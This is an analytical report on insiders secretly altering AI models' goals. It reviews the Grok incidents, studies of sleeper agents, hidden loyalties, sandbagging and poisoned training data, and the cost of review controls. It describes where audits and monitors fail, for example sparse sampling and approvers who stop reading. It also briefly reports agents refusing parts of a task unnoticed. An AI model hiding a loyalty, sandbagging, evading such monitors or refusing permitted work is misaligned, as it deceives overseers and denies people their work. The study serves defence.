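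Outsiders have only xAI's word that either change was unauthorised. The first protected Musk from criticism and the second promoted a claim he has often amplified, so some observers suspected that someone senior had ordered them. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) treats the two incidents as part of a pattern. Both changes could plausibly have come from a zealous employee or from an order that later became embarrassing. xAI could have resolved much of this uncertainty by publishing the record of who edited the prompt and who approved it.

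A chatbot's account of how it was programmed is poor evidence for or against tampering, and Grok's answers conflicted. It told some users that it had instructions to treat the genocide as real, but when CNBC asked whether someone had programmed it to promote the idea, it answered no.

The Decoder suggested that xAI might be steering Grok by means other than its prompt, such as further training, which would be more relevant to goal tampering. In tests in April 2025, Grok no longer named Musk and Trump as major sources of disinformation as it once had, although xAI said that the prompt was unchanged. When someone called for more openness about such methods, Babuschkin replied "Good point" without saying whether xAI used them. This is weak evidence of tampering, since a routine update to the model could also have softened its answers. Tampering through training would be harder to detect than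 the February instruction, which X users could read for themselves, because nobody can read a change to the weights.

### Grok 4 and Musk's opinions

In July 2025, xAI released Grok 4, and within days users found that it sometimes looked up Elon Musk's opinions before answering. The data scientist Jeremy Howard asked it about Israel and Palestine and found that 54 of its 64 citations concerned Musk's views, according to MacRumors' *Grok 4 'Truth-Seeking' AI Consults Musk's Stance on Sensitive Topics* (2025). The news site TechCrunch got similar results on other controversial topics.

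If someone had deliberately trained this into the model and kept quiet about it, it would be a crude secret loyalty. But Grok 4 openly showed users reasoning that included remarks about considering Musk's views, which a covertly loyal model would probably have hidden.

The programmer Simon Willison reproduced the behaviour and got Grok 4 to print its system prompt and search tool instructions, neither of which mentioned Musk. His best guess was that the model had information that xAI had built it and that Musk owned xAI, so its reasoning often led it to look up Musk's views when someone asked for its opinion. Another user had noticed that the answer could be very different if the question began "who should one" instead of "who do you". This fits Willison's guess, because only "who do you" asks for the model's own opinion.

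xAI soon gave much the same explanation and changed the prompt. In the statement, which Willison (2025) quoted, the company also described a similar fault. Asked for its surname, Grok 4 had none to give, so it searched the internet and found a viral meme in which it had called itself "MechaHitler". Both faults look like a model searching for facts about itself and taking whatever it finds.

The innocent explanation is probably right, but it relies on a guess and on the word of the company under suspicion. Outsiders can't check whether anyone at xAI chose training data with this result in mind, or saw the tendency before release and left it in. In November 2025, Grok called Musk fitter than the basketball player LeBron James and smarter than Albert Einstein. Musk blamed "adversarial prompting", meaning that users had manipulated the chatbot, as Engadget reported in *Elon Musk blames 'adversarial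 prompting' after Grok spewed embarrassing, sycophantic praise*. This episode is ambiguous too, because if models can come to favour their owners by accident, favouritism alone can't prove that anyone planted it.

### What would count as a demonstrated case

To show that an insider had tampered with a model's goals, someone would need to establish four things:

1. **Real use.** The model was in service, or a company was developing it for service. Researchers have planted loyalties in test models, but they did so openly and as an experiment.
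2. **A trained change.** The behaviour comes from the weights, so it persists when the system prompt is removed or replaced with a neutral one.
3. **Intent.** Someone caused the behaviour deliberately. The evidence might be altered training examples and a log of who altered them, messages discussing the plan, or a confession that matches the records.
4. **Secrecy or lack of authority.** The person had no permission, or hid the change from colleagues, auditors or users.

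The May 2025 incident does not meet the second point because the change was to the prompt. Grok 4's habit may well have come from its training, but there is no evidence that anyone intended it. At ByteDance there is good evidence of deliberate interference, including a partial admission, but no evidence that it changed the goals any model was trained to pursue.

Outside researchers could establish the behaviour themselves, as Howard and Willison did with Grok 4. If the weights were public, they could also run the model without the company's prompt. Proof of intent would almost certainly have to come from inside, because the training data, code history and access logs are private. The possible sources are the company, an auditor with deep access, a whistleblower, or a court that can demand documents. Whoever provided the proof would have to publish enough for others to check, such as the altered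 examples and a way to reproduce the behaviour. Outsiders could not verify a bare announcement that a rogue employee was responsible, just as they could not verify xAI's statements.

A company could easily miss such a case. The Goku team knew for months that something was wrong and had every reason to look for the cause, but still found it by luck. Well-made goal tampering wouldn't interrupt training, so nobody would be looking for it. In both Grok prompt incidents, according to public accounts, users raised the alarm, and they were reacting to a sentence they could read or to plainly absurd answers. They would be much less likely to notice a slight preference for one person that the model expressed only when it mattered.

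A company that found tampering might also keep it quiet. ByteDance dismissed Tian in August 2024 and informed the university, but didn't publicly confirm the dismissal until October, after posts about it had spread on Chinese social media (Rogelberg, 2024, *The company that owns TikTok just fired an intern who ‘maliciously interfered’*). That incident involved a research project and didn't affect customers. A company would have more reason to stay quiet if it had deployed a model altered to serve someone else's interests, because it would have to tell customers and might face lawsuits, lost contracts and imitators. If a senior executive were responsible, that executive might also influence the decision to disclose it.

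A company that kept no record of changes to its data might notice the effects of tampering without ever learning the cause. It would probably retrain the model and record the problem as a bug.

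## Would tampering be caught by testing the finished model?

Testing the finished model would sometimes catch tampering, but not reliably enough for a company to leave its training process unguarded. If companies could trust an audit to find any hidden goal, most controls during training would add cost but little safety. Researchers have tested such audits by planting hidden behaviour in their own models and asking other people, or other AI models, to find it. The auditors are good at finding simple backdoors and overt sabotage, but bad at finding a loyalty that rarely affects the model's behaviour, especially if they don't know whom it serves.

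In 2024, Hubinger and colleagues tested whether ordinary safety training would remove the kind of backdoor an insider might plant, using models they called "sleeper agents". According to Lamerton and Roger's summary, the backdoors survived the training and were more persistent in larger models. One kind of safety training could even make a backdoor harder to find. MacDiarmid and colleagues later detected sleeper agents with fairly simple measurements of the models' internal activity, but Lamerton and Roger consider it an open question whether this would work on models with more practice at deception.

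In 2025, Marks and colleagues tested this with a contest. They trained a model to have a hidden objective, which was to score well with the automated scoring system used in training, even where that system was flawed. Four teams who didn't know the objective tried to find it, and *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three succeeded. Only the teams with the training data succeeded. But tools for examining the model's internals could also recover the objective, so the contest doesn't show how much the training data contributed by itself.

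### Looking for loyalty to one politician

The objective in that contest served no particular person, but Lamerton and Roger tested for secret loyalty to a chosen politician, using their three disloyal models of 1.5 billion, 7 billion and 32 billion parameters. The loyalty appeared in about 70% of test conversations with users whose extreme views would benefit the politician, and almost never when the user was less extreme or supported someone else.

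Lamerton and Roger defined five levels of auditor knowledge and ran the same five kinds of test at each level. In one test, the auditor simply asked the model whom it served. In another, the auditor wrote the beginning of the model's answer and let the model finish it. Each test produced 30 answers per model, and the table adds up the results for all three models:

| What the auditor knew | Answers that revealed the loyalty |
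|---|---|
| 1. Models can have hidden objectives | 0 of 450 |
| 2. Models can have secret loyalties | 0 of 450 |
| 3. Also what activates this loyalty, but not whom it serves | 0 of 450 |
| 4. Also whom it serves, but not what activates it | 21 of 450 (4.7%) |
| 5. Both | 52 of 450 (11.6%) |

Knowing what activated the loyalty didn't help unless the auditor also knew the politician's name. A success rate of 4.7% may be more useful than it looks, because an auditor needs only one clear admission, and the original models, which lacked the loyalty, never produced one. An auditor who suspected the right person and kept asking would probably get an admission eventually.

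Recognising a real loyalty would be harder, because models under this kind of pressure often invent loyalties. An AI judge flagged 106 answers across all the models in the study, but 35 were false alarms. Lamerton and Roger removed these by checking each answer against the loyalty they had planted, which a real auditor wouldn't know.

They also used Petri, an AI agent that holds long conversations with a model and scores them for worrying behaviour. At the first four levels, it scored the disloyal models much like ordinary ones. At the fifth, human readers saw the loyal behaviour in 40% to 50% of conversations, depending on the model. But they also saw loyal-looking answers in 70% of conversations with the smallest model before its loyalty training, so a suspicious answer is weak evidence of tampering without a baseline for comparison.

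An auditor could compare test results across suspected beneficiaries. When Lamerton and Roger ran the fixed tests on the middle-sized model with different politicians' names, the detection rate was 18% for the real beneficiary and 4% to 8% for each of four others. These tests were at the fifth level, where the auditor already knows what activates the loyalty. A real auditor would have to guess both the person and the condition, and Lamerton and Roger think trying every combination would cost too much.

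This may be too pessimistic for a list of suspects as short as Banerjee's list of about 25 names. An auditor who tried 100 conditions for each name, with 20 conversations per combination, would need 50,000 conversations, which a large AI company could afford. Banerjee's longer list of up to 2,000 people would require up to four million. In either case, the right condition might not be among the 100.

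Lamerton and Roger's experiment was limited to three open models far smaller than the ones leading companies sell, and nobody examined their internals. The number of trials was small. When a test reveals nothing in 30 answers, the true rate could still be as high as 11%. The loyalty was also so narrow that it often failed to appear even when an auditor set up the right situation, so there was less to find than in a model that constantly looked for chances to help its beneficiary. The experiment can't show whether such a model would give itself away more often or be much better at hiding.

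### Reading the training data instead

Lamerton and Roger also compared questioning a model with reading its training data. They trained three more versions of the middle-sized model on data that was 12.5%, 6.25% or 3.125% poisoned; the rest was ordinary conversations. All three became loyal. When auditors who knew the politician's name ran the fixed tests on them, only 2 of 450 answers revealed the loyalty.

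Then Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, read 100 random conversations from each dataset and rated each from 1 to 5 for how concerning it would be as training data. Its instructions didn't mention politicians or loyalties. Five of the seven top-rated conversations in the 12.5% dataset were poisoned, as were three of five in the 6.25% dataset and one of three in the 3.125% dataset.

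These counts are so small that the result for the most diluted dataset could be luck. Three conversations picked at random from it would have about a 9% chance of including at least one poisoned example. The other two results almost certainly weren't luck. The monitor gave its top rating to fewer than half of the poisoned conversations, since a random sample of 100 from each dataset would contain about 12, 6 and 3 of them, respectively. But as Lamerton and Roger point out, a single correct flag is enough to start an investigation. On the same three models, a cheap monitor with no hints did better than auditors who already knew the beneficiary.

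It is less clear how well this would work against a careful insider. On the most diluted dataset, the monitor flagged about a third of the poisoned conversations and two in every hundred harmless ones. If it did as well in the earlier example, where an engineer rewrote 300 of 40,000 conversations to favour an investor, it would flag about 100 poisoned conversations and 800 harmless ones. A small team could read all 900 in a few days. But Lamerton and Roger's poisoned examples encouraged things like political violence and sabotage, which almost any reader would find alarming. The monitor would probably give slightly flattering remarks about an investor a much lower rating. Other work from 2026 also finds that screening training data can fail.

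### Better tests and tools that look inside the model

Auditors have better tools than those five tests, and these tools work well against some kinds of tampering. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US government research programme on backdoors, describes a scanner that detects language-model backdoors triggered by a fixed phrase. The scanner scored 0.98 on average, where 1 means always ranking a tampered model as more suspicious than a clean one and 0.5 means guessing. Rival methods averaged 0.61.

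Anthropic tested its pre-release audit on three models it had built to be saboteurs, and the audit exposed all three. However, the automated auditor identified only one. A person found the evidence against the other two by reading the conversations the auditor had rated most worrying. Anthropic concluded that the audit would probably catch an overt saboteur, which is much easier to catch than a model with a secret loyalty.

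AuditBench is a broader test, with 56 models that each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. An AI investigator, again Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each model and then made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. With ordinary conversation alone, at least one guess was right in 35.5% of runs. The most useful extra tool, which had a second AI write many varied prompts, raised this to 58%. Tools that examined the models' internals did worse than the best prompting tools. On the group of models hardest to audit, no tool beat ordinary conversation by more than about two percentage points.

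These figures come from a test that favored the auditors in some ways. The investigator got ten guesses, and every model was hiding something, so it could never wrongly flag a clean one. But the investigator, Haiku 4.5, is a small model from 2025, and a stronger one might do considerably better. Sheshadri and colleagues found that the investigator often had good evidence but drew the wrong conclusion. For example, it received summaries of a model growing more and more enthusiastic during conversations, and mistook this for flattery.

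Some newer methods try to make the model describe itself. *Introspection Adapters* (Shenoy, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a small add-on trained to make a model report behaviours it has learned. With it, the investigator succeeded in 59% of AuditBench runs, compared with 53% for the next-best tool tested and 44% for the best tool that examined the model's internals. Sheshadri and colleagues report 58% for their own best tool, so the improvement may be very small. On a reconstruction of the model from the 2025 contest, the add-on revealed 16 of the 52 planted behaviours, compared with 2 without it, but never the objective behind them. An auditor of a secretly loyal model might likewise find odd behaviours without learning whom the model was loyal to.

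Auditors can also compare the suspect model with one they believe to be clean. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) trained a clean model to copy the suspect's internal activity on ordinary prompts, then looked for prompts on which the two still differed. The auditor doesn't need to guess the trigger or the behaviour, which is a big advantage over most other methods.

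One of Haselhorst and colleagues' test models gave politically slanted answers only if a user both claimed to work for the federal government and asked about policy. The method ranked 518 groups of prompts by how suspicious they looked. Its top ten scored 0.32 for relevance to the hidden behaviour, on a scale from 0 to 1, while a random order would score 0.02. This result is useful but far from conclusive. The researchers had deliberately included a few groups of prompts close to the triggers. They expect any large collection to contain some groups like these, but an auditor couldn't be sure of that.

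The newest method requires a guess about the behaviour, but not about its trigger. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) gave models a little training on blatant examples of a suspected behaviour while keeping most of their parameters fixed. A model with the behaviour already hidden in it learned to show it openly much faster than a model without it. This difference separated five test models from their clean counterparts after ten kinds of prompting had failed to do so.

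It also worked on seven AuditBench models, though the pro-Russian one was not among them. An auditor looking for a secret loyalty this way would presumably need a set of examples for each suspected beneficiary, which seems feasible for a short list. Kane and colleagues haven't yet compared the method with others in a realistic audit.

All these results come from models that researchers altered on purpose, so it is hard to know how well they apply to real tampering. Sheshadri and colleagues suspect that their models are easier to audit than a model whose bad behaviour arose in a less concentrated way. But Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, found that careless training can damage a test model's general abilities. They also found that one common tool for reading a model's internals works less well on damaged models, so experiments on such models could make the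 tool look worse than it is.

### False alarms

Audits that wrongly flag normal models are also a problem, because a company that delayed a release every time an audit raised suspicion would soon stop listening to its auditors. The clearest evidence comes from a contest at the UK AI Security Institute, described in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025). A team of three or four people had to decide which of five models were sandbagging, or hiding their true abilities during tests. After 160 hours, the team had classified one model correctly. It had missed one of the two sandbagging models and flagged all three normal ones, whose odd but harmless behavior looked suspicious. With another 80 hours and permission to retrain the models, it got two out of five right, which is still worse than guessing.

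Five models and one team are too few to estimate an error rate, and a model that hides an ability is different from one that serves a particular person. But commercial models also have many odd habits. Grok 4, for example, searched for Musk's opinions. In *RSI Control* (2026), an AI auditor examined finished models and named the planted objective in only a third of runs, with a false-positive rate of 36%.

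### What training records add

Training records would help auditors with the two things they find hardest, knowing what to look for and having something clean to compare the model with. Sheshadri and colleagues note that checking whether evidence supports a hypothesis is easy, but thinking of the right hypothesis is hard. In Lamerton and Roger's tests, the politician's name made the difference between finding nothing and finding something. A log showing that someone had rewritten 300 conversations, many of them about the same investor, would let auditors start with that investor instead of spending their effort on 2,000 other people.

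Checkpoints saved before the tampering could supply the clean comparison. When Shenoy and colleagues trained their add-on on a clean model and then used it on altered versions of that model, it reported two hidden behaviours in 22% and 26% of answers. The rates fell to 8% and 10% when they trained the add-on on a model that already had the behaviours. An auditor without an earlier checkpoint would have to train the add-on on the finished model, or borrow another company's model and hope that it was clean and similar enough.

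Records can also help settle whether a suspicious habit is an accident, if someone can find the training examples behind it. Software can narrow the search, which is difficult in a very large dataset. In *DataDignity* (2026), the best method listed the document behind a model's answer among its top ten candidates 52% of the time, compared with 37% for the best existing search method. The test used made-up encyclopedia articles, each with its own facts. A loyalty spread thinly over thousands of examples would probably be harder to trace.

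None of this works unless somebody competent reads the records. In *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (2026), auditors with complete records of AI research projects often failed to notice deliberate sabotage. If the poisoned data looks innocent, a perfect record of it may too, and then testing the model is the only way left to notice a problem. Companies therefore need both records and testing, and at least one already uses both to some extent. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), about its model Claude Mythos Preview, includes training-data monitoring in its evidence on whether the model is safe.

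One advantage of testing over record-keeping is that a company can do it later. If the company keeps a copy of the weights, it can run a better audit on this year's model next year, but it can't go back and record who changed the training data.

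## What do the controls cost in work, money and computing?

Nobody has published a measurement of what training-integrity controls cost an AI company. Davidson and colleagues concede that many of their proposals would take a long time to build and would keep slowing people down afterwards, but they give no figures. Banerjee and Aarne also acknowledge costs without measuring them. The best evidence comes from ordinary software companies, many of which have for years required a second person to approve changes. It suggests that approval is a small burden if a company requires it only for changes that reach a released model, and a large one if every experiment has to wait for it.

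### Building the system and keeping the records

A company first has to write software that blocks unapproved changes, move its data and code to places the software controls, and get people to use it. Google's *Binary Authorization for Borg* describes how the company did this for the programs that run its services. Borg runs Google's software across its data centres. Before it starts a program that can reach sensitive data, it normally checks that the code passed the company's review, which requires approval from at least one engineer other than the author, and that the program was built from that code.

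Google found this easier to introduce because most of its teams already shared one code repository, one review process and one way of building software. Even so, it had to recruit volunteers to go first, set up a team to manage the change, and find someone in each product team to take responsibility for it. An AI company whose researchers keep datasets in shared folders and code in personal directories would have more work to do. Anthropic seems to be partly in this position. According to its *Risk Report* (2026), research code reaches the main codebase less consistently than infrastructure code, so the AI monitor that checks proposed changes there covers research less well.

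Storing the records is cheap by comparison, unless the company tries to keep everything. Suppose a model has 5 trillion parameters, each stored in two bytes, and storage costs $20 per terabyte per month, roughly what cloud companies charge. Each checkpoint of the weights would then take up 10 terabytes. Keeping a hundred checkpoints would cost about $20,000 a month, and keeping a write-once copy of 100 trillion tokens of training text would cost perhaps $8,000 a month. A company that can afford to train such a model can easily afford both. But if it saved the weights at each of a million training steps, it would pay $200 million a month, which is why Banerjee and Aarne expect complete records to be impractical.

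Fingerprinting a set of weights takes little computing, because a computer only has to read the file once. Rerunning part of the training to check it would take far more, because the rerun uses as much computing as the original. Checking 5% of a run this way would add about 5% to the computing used, even if researchers found a way to make large runs repeat exactly.

Records also create legal risk. Davidson and colleagues warn that a court could demand a company's logs and use them as evidence against it. The risk probably depends on what the logs contain. A list of who changed which dataset, and who approved it, reveals much less than a record of every conversation employees had with an AI model. Some of the proposals, such as logging how staff use models, would require recording those conversations.

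A company may also face awkward questions if it has no logs. In 2026, after security incidents during tests of AI models, the office of US Representative Casar sent Anthropic a letter asking whether anyone had collected the test environments' network logs and who was responsible for reviewing them. Answering "no" to the first question would also have been embarrassing. The legal cost of keeping logs is therefore smaller than the possible lawsuits alone would suggest, though nobody has estimated it.

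### Reviewing and waiting at software companies

The most detailed figures on reviewers' time come from Google. Sadowski and colleagues (2018) studied the logs of about 9 million reviewed changes, made between 2014 and 2016, and tracked how long developers spent reviewing over five weeks. The average was 3.2 hours a week, or 8% of a 40-hour week, and the median was 2.6 hours, or 6.5%. The median developer wrote about three changes a week and reviewed four.

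At Google, half of all changes got through the whole review process in under four hours. Comparable medians were about 15 to 24 hours at Microsoft and 17.5 hours at the chipmaker AMD. Sadowski and colleagues suggest that Google was faster because people there expected quick answers and because it usually required only one reviewer. Its changes were also small, with a median of 24 lines. Developers waited less than an hour for a first response to a small change and about five hours for a very large one.

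Changes spend most of this delay waiting rather than being read. *Mining Code Review Data to Understand Waiting Times Between Acceptance and Merging* (2022) identifies two waits, one before anyone first responds and one between a reviewer's acceptance and the change joining the main code. Software can remove much of the second wait by adding a change automatically once someone accepts it. The first is harder to remove because the reviewer has other work to do.

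Who gives the approval also matters. DORA, a research programme now run by Google, surveys software companies about how they work. DORA (2019) advised companies to have colleagues review each change instead of requiring approval from a board or senior manager outside the team. According to DORA's *Streamlining change approval*, companies that required outside approval delivered software more slowly, and there was no evidence that their changes failed less often. Teams facing a slow process tend to release their changes in large batches, which are riskier. People far from the work may also not understand what they are approving.

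DORA's surveys can't prove that heavy approval processes caused the poor results, since companies with fragile software might be more likely to adopt them. The failures the surveys cover are mostly accidents, such as an update that breaks a service. An outside board that is poor at spotting accidents might still deter an insider who would otherwise only have to persuade a friend to approve the change. But the finding on speed should worry anyone who wants a central committee to approve every change to a model's training.

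DORA's alternative is for a colleague to review the change in the software the team already uses, which DORA says can satisfy rules on separation of duties. This costs much less, but the colleague probably has the same boss as the author. The review would work against a lone engineer but do little to stop a manager who could pressure both the author and the reviewer.

### How far this carries over to AI research

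Product code at an AI company is much like product code anywhere else. A second person can read and approve changes to the system prompt, the software that serves the model and the scripts for a final training run. Google's figures should be a reasonable guide here, although they predate AI coding tools and come from a company that had been refining its review process for years.

Research is different because most training runs are experiments that never become part of a product. Google exempts some work from human review before deployment, and its main example is the iterative development of machine-learning code, where it relies on other controls. Sadowski and colleagues didn't interview research scientists, but one of Google's first employees told them that the company introduced code review as it moved from a research codebase, built for quick prototypes, to one that future engineers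 would have to maintain.

Waiting for approval could slow researchers badly. Suppose each experiment takes two hours and its result determines what to try next. Without approvals, a researcher can run four in an eight-hour day. If each one must first wait four hours, roughly the median at Google, the researcher can finish only one, even if the reviewer spends just 15 minutes on it. Researchers can fill the gaps by running several lines of work at once, so they would usually lose less time than this, but they could still lose far more than the reviewer spends.

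Waiting for approval could also leave expensive chips idle. If 1,000 chips cost $2 an hour each and nobody has another job ready for them, a four-hour delay wastes $8,000 and a 24-hour delay wastes $48,000. Large companies usually have a queue of jobs, so this should happen mainly with the biggest runs, which need most of a cluster at once. A company can reduce the problem by getting approvals before it reserves the machines.

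It is probably right to let experiments run freely and require approval only when their data or code goes into a production model, but this postpones some of the reviewing instead of eliminating it. After three months of experiments, a researcher may hand over a dataset that has changed forty times. The reviewer then has to understand all forty changes at once, and Sadowski and colleagues cite earlier studies in which reviewers made fewer useful comments as changes got larger. Keeping automatic records during the experiments would help, because the reviewer could see how the dataset changed without the researcher having to stop for permission.

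Google also limits delays in emergencies. An engineer can override the block to repair a broken service, but must give a reason, and the system keeps a copy of the code and notifies the central security team. An AI company would need something similar for a training run that fails overnight. An insider could abuse the override, but using it would draw attention to the change.

A less visible drawback of keeping teams apart is that people who can't see each other's work can't combine ideas or notice each other's mistakes. When the training of ByteDance's video generator kept failing, the team had to consider the hardware, the data, the settings and the code. A team allowed to see only one of these would have struggled even more. Google's developers also told Sadowski and colleagues that reviews across different teams or roles led to delays and misunderstandings.

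Code review partly has the opposite effect, since Google wanted it to ensure that more than one person knew each piece of code. A company worried about losing ideas could therefore rely more on approval and less on secrecy between teams. Having separate teams for the specification, the data and the training doesn't strictly require secrecy, because people can be allowed to read work they aren't allowed to change. That access would still expose the data filters to anyone planning to evade them, which is why Banerjee and Aarne want to divide up knowledge of the filters.

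### Review time at a company of 300 people

In a hypothetical company, 300 people each make four changes a week to training data, code or settings. If a second person spends 15 minutes reviewing each change, review takes 300 hours a week, or 2.5% of the 12,000 hours the staff work. If only one change in ten reaches a production run and the company reviews only those, review takes 30 hours a week, or 0.25%.

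The result depends a lot on how long a review takes. Reviewers at Google spent a median of 2.6 hours on a median of four reviews, or about 39 minutes each, though dividing one median by another gives only a rough figure. Reviews of production changes might take an hour if each change combines many earlier experiments.

| Time per review | Company reviews every change | Company reviews one change in ten |
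|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 300 hours a week (2.5%) | 30 hours a week (0.25%) |
| 39 minutes | 780 hours a week (6.5%) | 78 hours a week (0.65%) |
| 1 hour | 1,200 hours a week (10%) | 120 hours a week (1%) |

If each employee costs the company $1 million a year, including shares and overheads, spending 15 minutes reviewing each change would cost $7.5 million a year. Reviewing one change in ten would cost $750,000, or $3 million if each review took an hour. Companies already review much of their production code to catch bugs, so not all of this would be an extra cost. Most of the added work would be reviewing changes to datasets, scoring rules and prompts, which may get less scrutiny now.

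These figures leave out the time authors spend explaining and correcting their changes. They also depend on someone being able to tell in advance which changes will reach production. If that is unclear, cautious managers may send every change for review, which would move the figures towards those in the middle column.

### What AI companies have said about friction

Anthropic has published more about this than most of its rivals, and its statements are mildly encouraging. In May 2025, it reported that it had added more than 100 security controls as part of its ASL-3 safeguards, which are stronger protections meant mainly to stop outsiders from stealing or misusing its models. Anyone who needed access to a model's weights had to use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's permission, which expired after a limited time. Anthropic also required extra reviews for some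 changes to code repositories that contained weights or security systems.

Anthropic said it had strengthened code review "without significantly reducing engineering velocity". It gave no measurements, and a company has reasons to describe its own security as strong and painless. The extra reviews also covered only some of its code, and the overall safeguards weren't designed to stop sophisticated insiders. The statement is still useful evidence that a fast-moving AI company can require second approvals in sensitive places without most of its engineers finding the delay intolerable.

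According to the same report, 5.2% of Anthropic's employees worked in security or closely related jobs. That is a substantial expense, but it covers everything from guarding offices to protecting customers' data, and training-integrity controls would account for only part of it. Some of the same people and systems could also be used for both training integrity and other security work. For example, extending two-person approval from weight access to dataset changes would probably cost much less than building a new approval system.

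Anthropic has been less optimistic about extreme measures. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, a public list of safety goals, describes a project to study how AI development would work under very strict security, including networks cut off from the outside world. In May 2026, Anthropic doubted that such networks would be feasible within one or two years. It also postponed the project's first deadline from mid-May to the end of September to free resources for more general security improvements.

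By October, Anthropic had built prototype environments and was running work in them to find out how much they would reduce productivity. The debate lacks this kind of measurement, and Anthropic hasn't published a result. It said it planned to run models in isolated environments soon, which suggests that using a finished model in such an environment is easier than doing research in one.

Anthropic has also stopped routinely checking a sample of its post-training data and scoring for consistency with Claude's constitution, because the check found nothing that existing reviews weren't already catching. A later rerun flagged nothing either. The decision seems reasonable for a check that wasn't designed to catch a skilled insider. It also shows that even a safety-minded company may drop a control that takes up people's time and never finds anything.

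Automatic controls may last longer because they need less attention from staff. Anthropic now digitally signs all text passing to and from its models internally, so that it can detect alterations. Once such a system works, nobody has to stop and approve anything. The company also aims to have central records of all its critical AI development by January 2027. AI would search these records for suspicious behaviour by people or models.

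A company may also have to delay training after something goes wrong. According to the letter from Casar's office, OpenAI held back its largest planned training run while it checked its safeguards, after an incident involving an internal research model. The incident wasn't a case of goal tampering, and nobody has said what the pause cost. But delaying one enormous run could easily cost more than many years of the reviews in the example above, and give rivals time to catch up.

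### Whether AI agents make the controls cheaper

AI agents can already do much of the reading. In February 2026, Anthropic had a model check at least 10% of the code edits and commands that coding agents made for more than 90% of its employees. The model raised about 10,000 flags a week. Other models discarded common false alarms and summarised the rest, and a researcher read the summaries and about 20 full transcripts. By August, the number of cases sent to people had risen to about 50 a week, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). If each case takes half an hour to read, that is 25 hours of work a week, less than one full-time job.

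Agents can also check a claim against many internal records faster than any person. Anthropic gave Claude access to its internal messages, documents and code and asked whether a draft of the August report misrepresented what the company knew. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Claude took 24 minutes and made three criticisms, including that one section was more reassuring than the evidence justified. An employee would probably have needed days. An auditor could similarly use an agent to compare a training log with the stated reasons for each change.

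But agents also make many more changes, as the eightfold rise in Anthropic's code output suggests. If the 300 people in the example made eight times as many changes, spending 15 minutes reviewing each one would take 2,400 hours a week, or 20% of everyone's time. Reviewing one in ten would take 2%. The extra code could instead come from larger changes, but those take longer to read.

People who have to approve many requests seem to read them less carefully. Anthropic's employees are usually asked to approve unfamiliar commands before its coding agent runs them. The company admitted in February that this check looked weak even against simple attempts to disguise a harmful command. Nearly all the commands are harmless, so people stop paying attention, and most users let the agent make code changes without asking. Webull reported that Claude agents refused parts of a task and no human operator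 noticed until a manual review three days later. A second approver who clicks "accept" without looking provides almost no protection, although the approval also costs the company almost nothing.

Companies will therefore have to rely heavily on AI reviewers, and it isn't clear how good they are. Anthropic's monitor caught 91% of 187 artificial attacks, but the company hadn't tested the filter that then discarded many of its flags. Some of the monitoring is also cheap because it skips so much. In August, one monitor checked a quarter of the important actions by common coding agents but only 0.2% of most other tool-use traffic. Sampling like this can find a habit that shows up thousands of times but would probably miss a single edit to a dataset, so a control on production data has to examine every change.

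In *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs*, Banerjee suggests monitoring only the instructions that people give to agents. This could keep costs down as agents multiply, because the cost would grow with the number of employees instead. It works only if the company logs every route by which people can give instructions.

Agents should have little effect on the cost of hashes, logs and write-once storage, because computers already do that work and storing eight times as many log entries is still cheap. The extra volume mainly adds work for the people who approve changes. A company could have AI review every change and ask people to approve only those that enter a production model, which would take about 2% of staff time in the busier version of the example. It could reduce that share further by having agents combine small edits and explain them clearly, but the approvers would then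 be relying on explanations written by the systems they are supposed to check.

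## How much would a company lose to its competitors?

A company that required a second approval only for changes to its production models would probably fall about a day behind its competitors each year, or about a week if AI agents multiplied the number of changes. Requiring approval for every change could put it nine days to more than two months behind. Leads in AI seem to last weeks or months, so the lightest controls would hardly affect a company's position, but the heaviest could erase most of its lead.

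### Turning lost hours into lost days

The simplest assumption is that a company that loses 2.5% of its staff's time makes 2.5% less progress, which puts it about nine days behind after a year. The table applies this assumption to the hypothetical company of 300 people, with 15 minutes per review, and compares the delays with leads of three and six months.

| What the company reviews | Staff time lost | Delay after a year | Share of a three-month lead | Share of a six-month lead |
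|---|---|---|---|---|
| One change in ten | 0.25% | 1 day | 1% | 0.5% |
| One change in ten, with agents making eight times as many changes | 2% | 7 days | 8% | 4% |
| Every change | 2.5% | 9 days | 10% | 5% |
| Every change, with agents making eight times as many | 20% | 73 days | 80% | 40% |

Real leads are hard to measure because outsiders can compare only released models, and the leading companies have stronger unreleased ones. The best Chinese models seem to be some months behind the best American ones. The gaps between the leading American companies are probably smaller, and a single release can change the order. The delays also add up. A company that lost 2.5% every year while its rivals lost nothing would be more than a month behind after four years.

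The conversion may overstate the delay, because AI research needs chips as well as people. If a company's experiments are already waiting for chips, its staff can review changes in the meantime, and the company may lose almost no time. If staff time and computing power mattered equally, losing 2.5% of staff time would slow the company by about 1.25%, or four to five days a year. But the conversion may understate the delay, because it leaves out the time people spend waiting for approval.

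The conversion becomes much less reliable if AI starts doing most of the research, because better AI could then produce still better AI sooner. If AI research made three years' progress in four months, as Davidson thinks it might, its pace would be nine times the recent one. A rival nine days ahead would then have a lead worth about 80 days at the recent pace, and each hour a company spent waiting for a human approver would set it back by the equivalent of nine hours. The company would be strongly tempted to drop any control that relied on people, just when a loyalty planted in the next model could do the most harm.

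Nobody knows whether progress will speed up this much. IFP's *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D*, a think-tank report, finds empirical support for rapid progress towards fully automated AI research, but describes the resulting acceleration as less well understood. The table is therefore a fair guide for now, but it would be a poor one if AI did nearly all the research.

### Why a careful company might refuse to go first

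Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the companies' situation to a prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone would be better off if all cooperated, but each does better by not cooperating, whatever the others do. Every AI company might prefer that all of them protect their training, yet each could gain by avoiding the delay this causes while its rivals accept it. A company that went first could lose customers, and with them the money for chips and staff.

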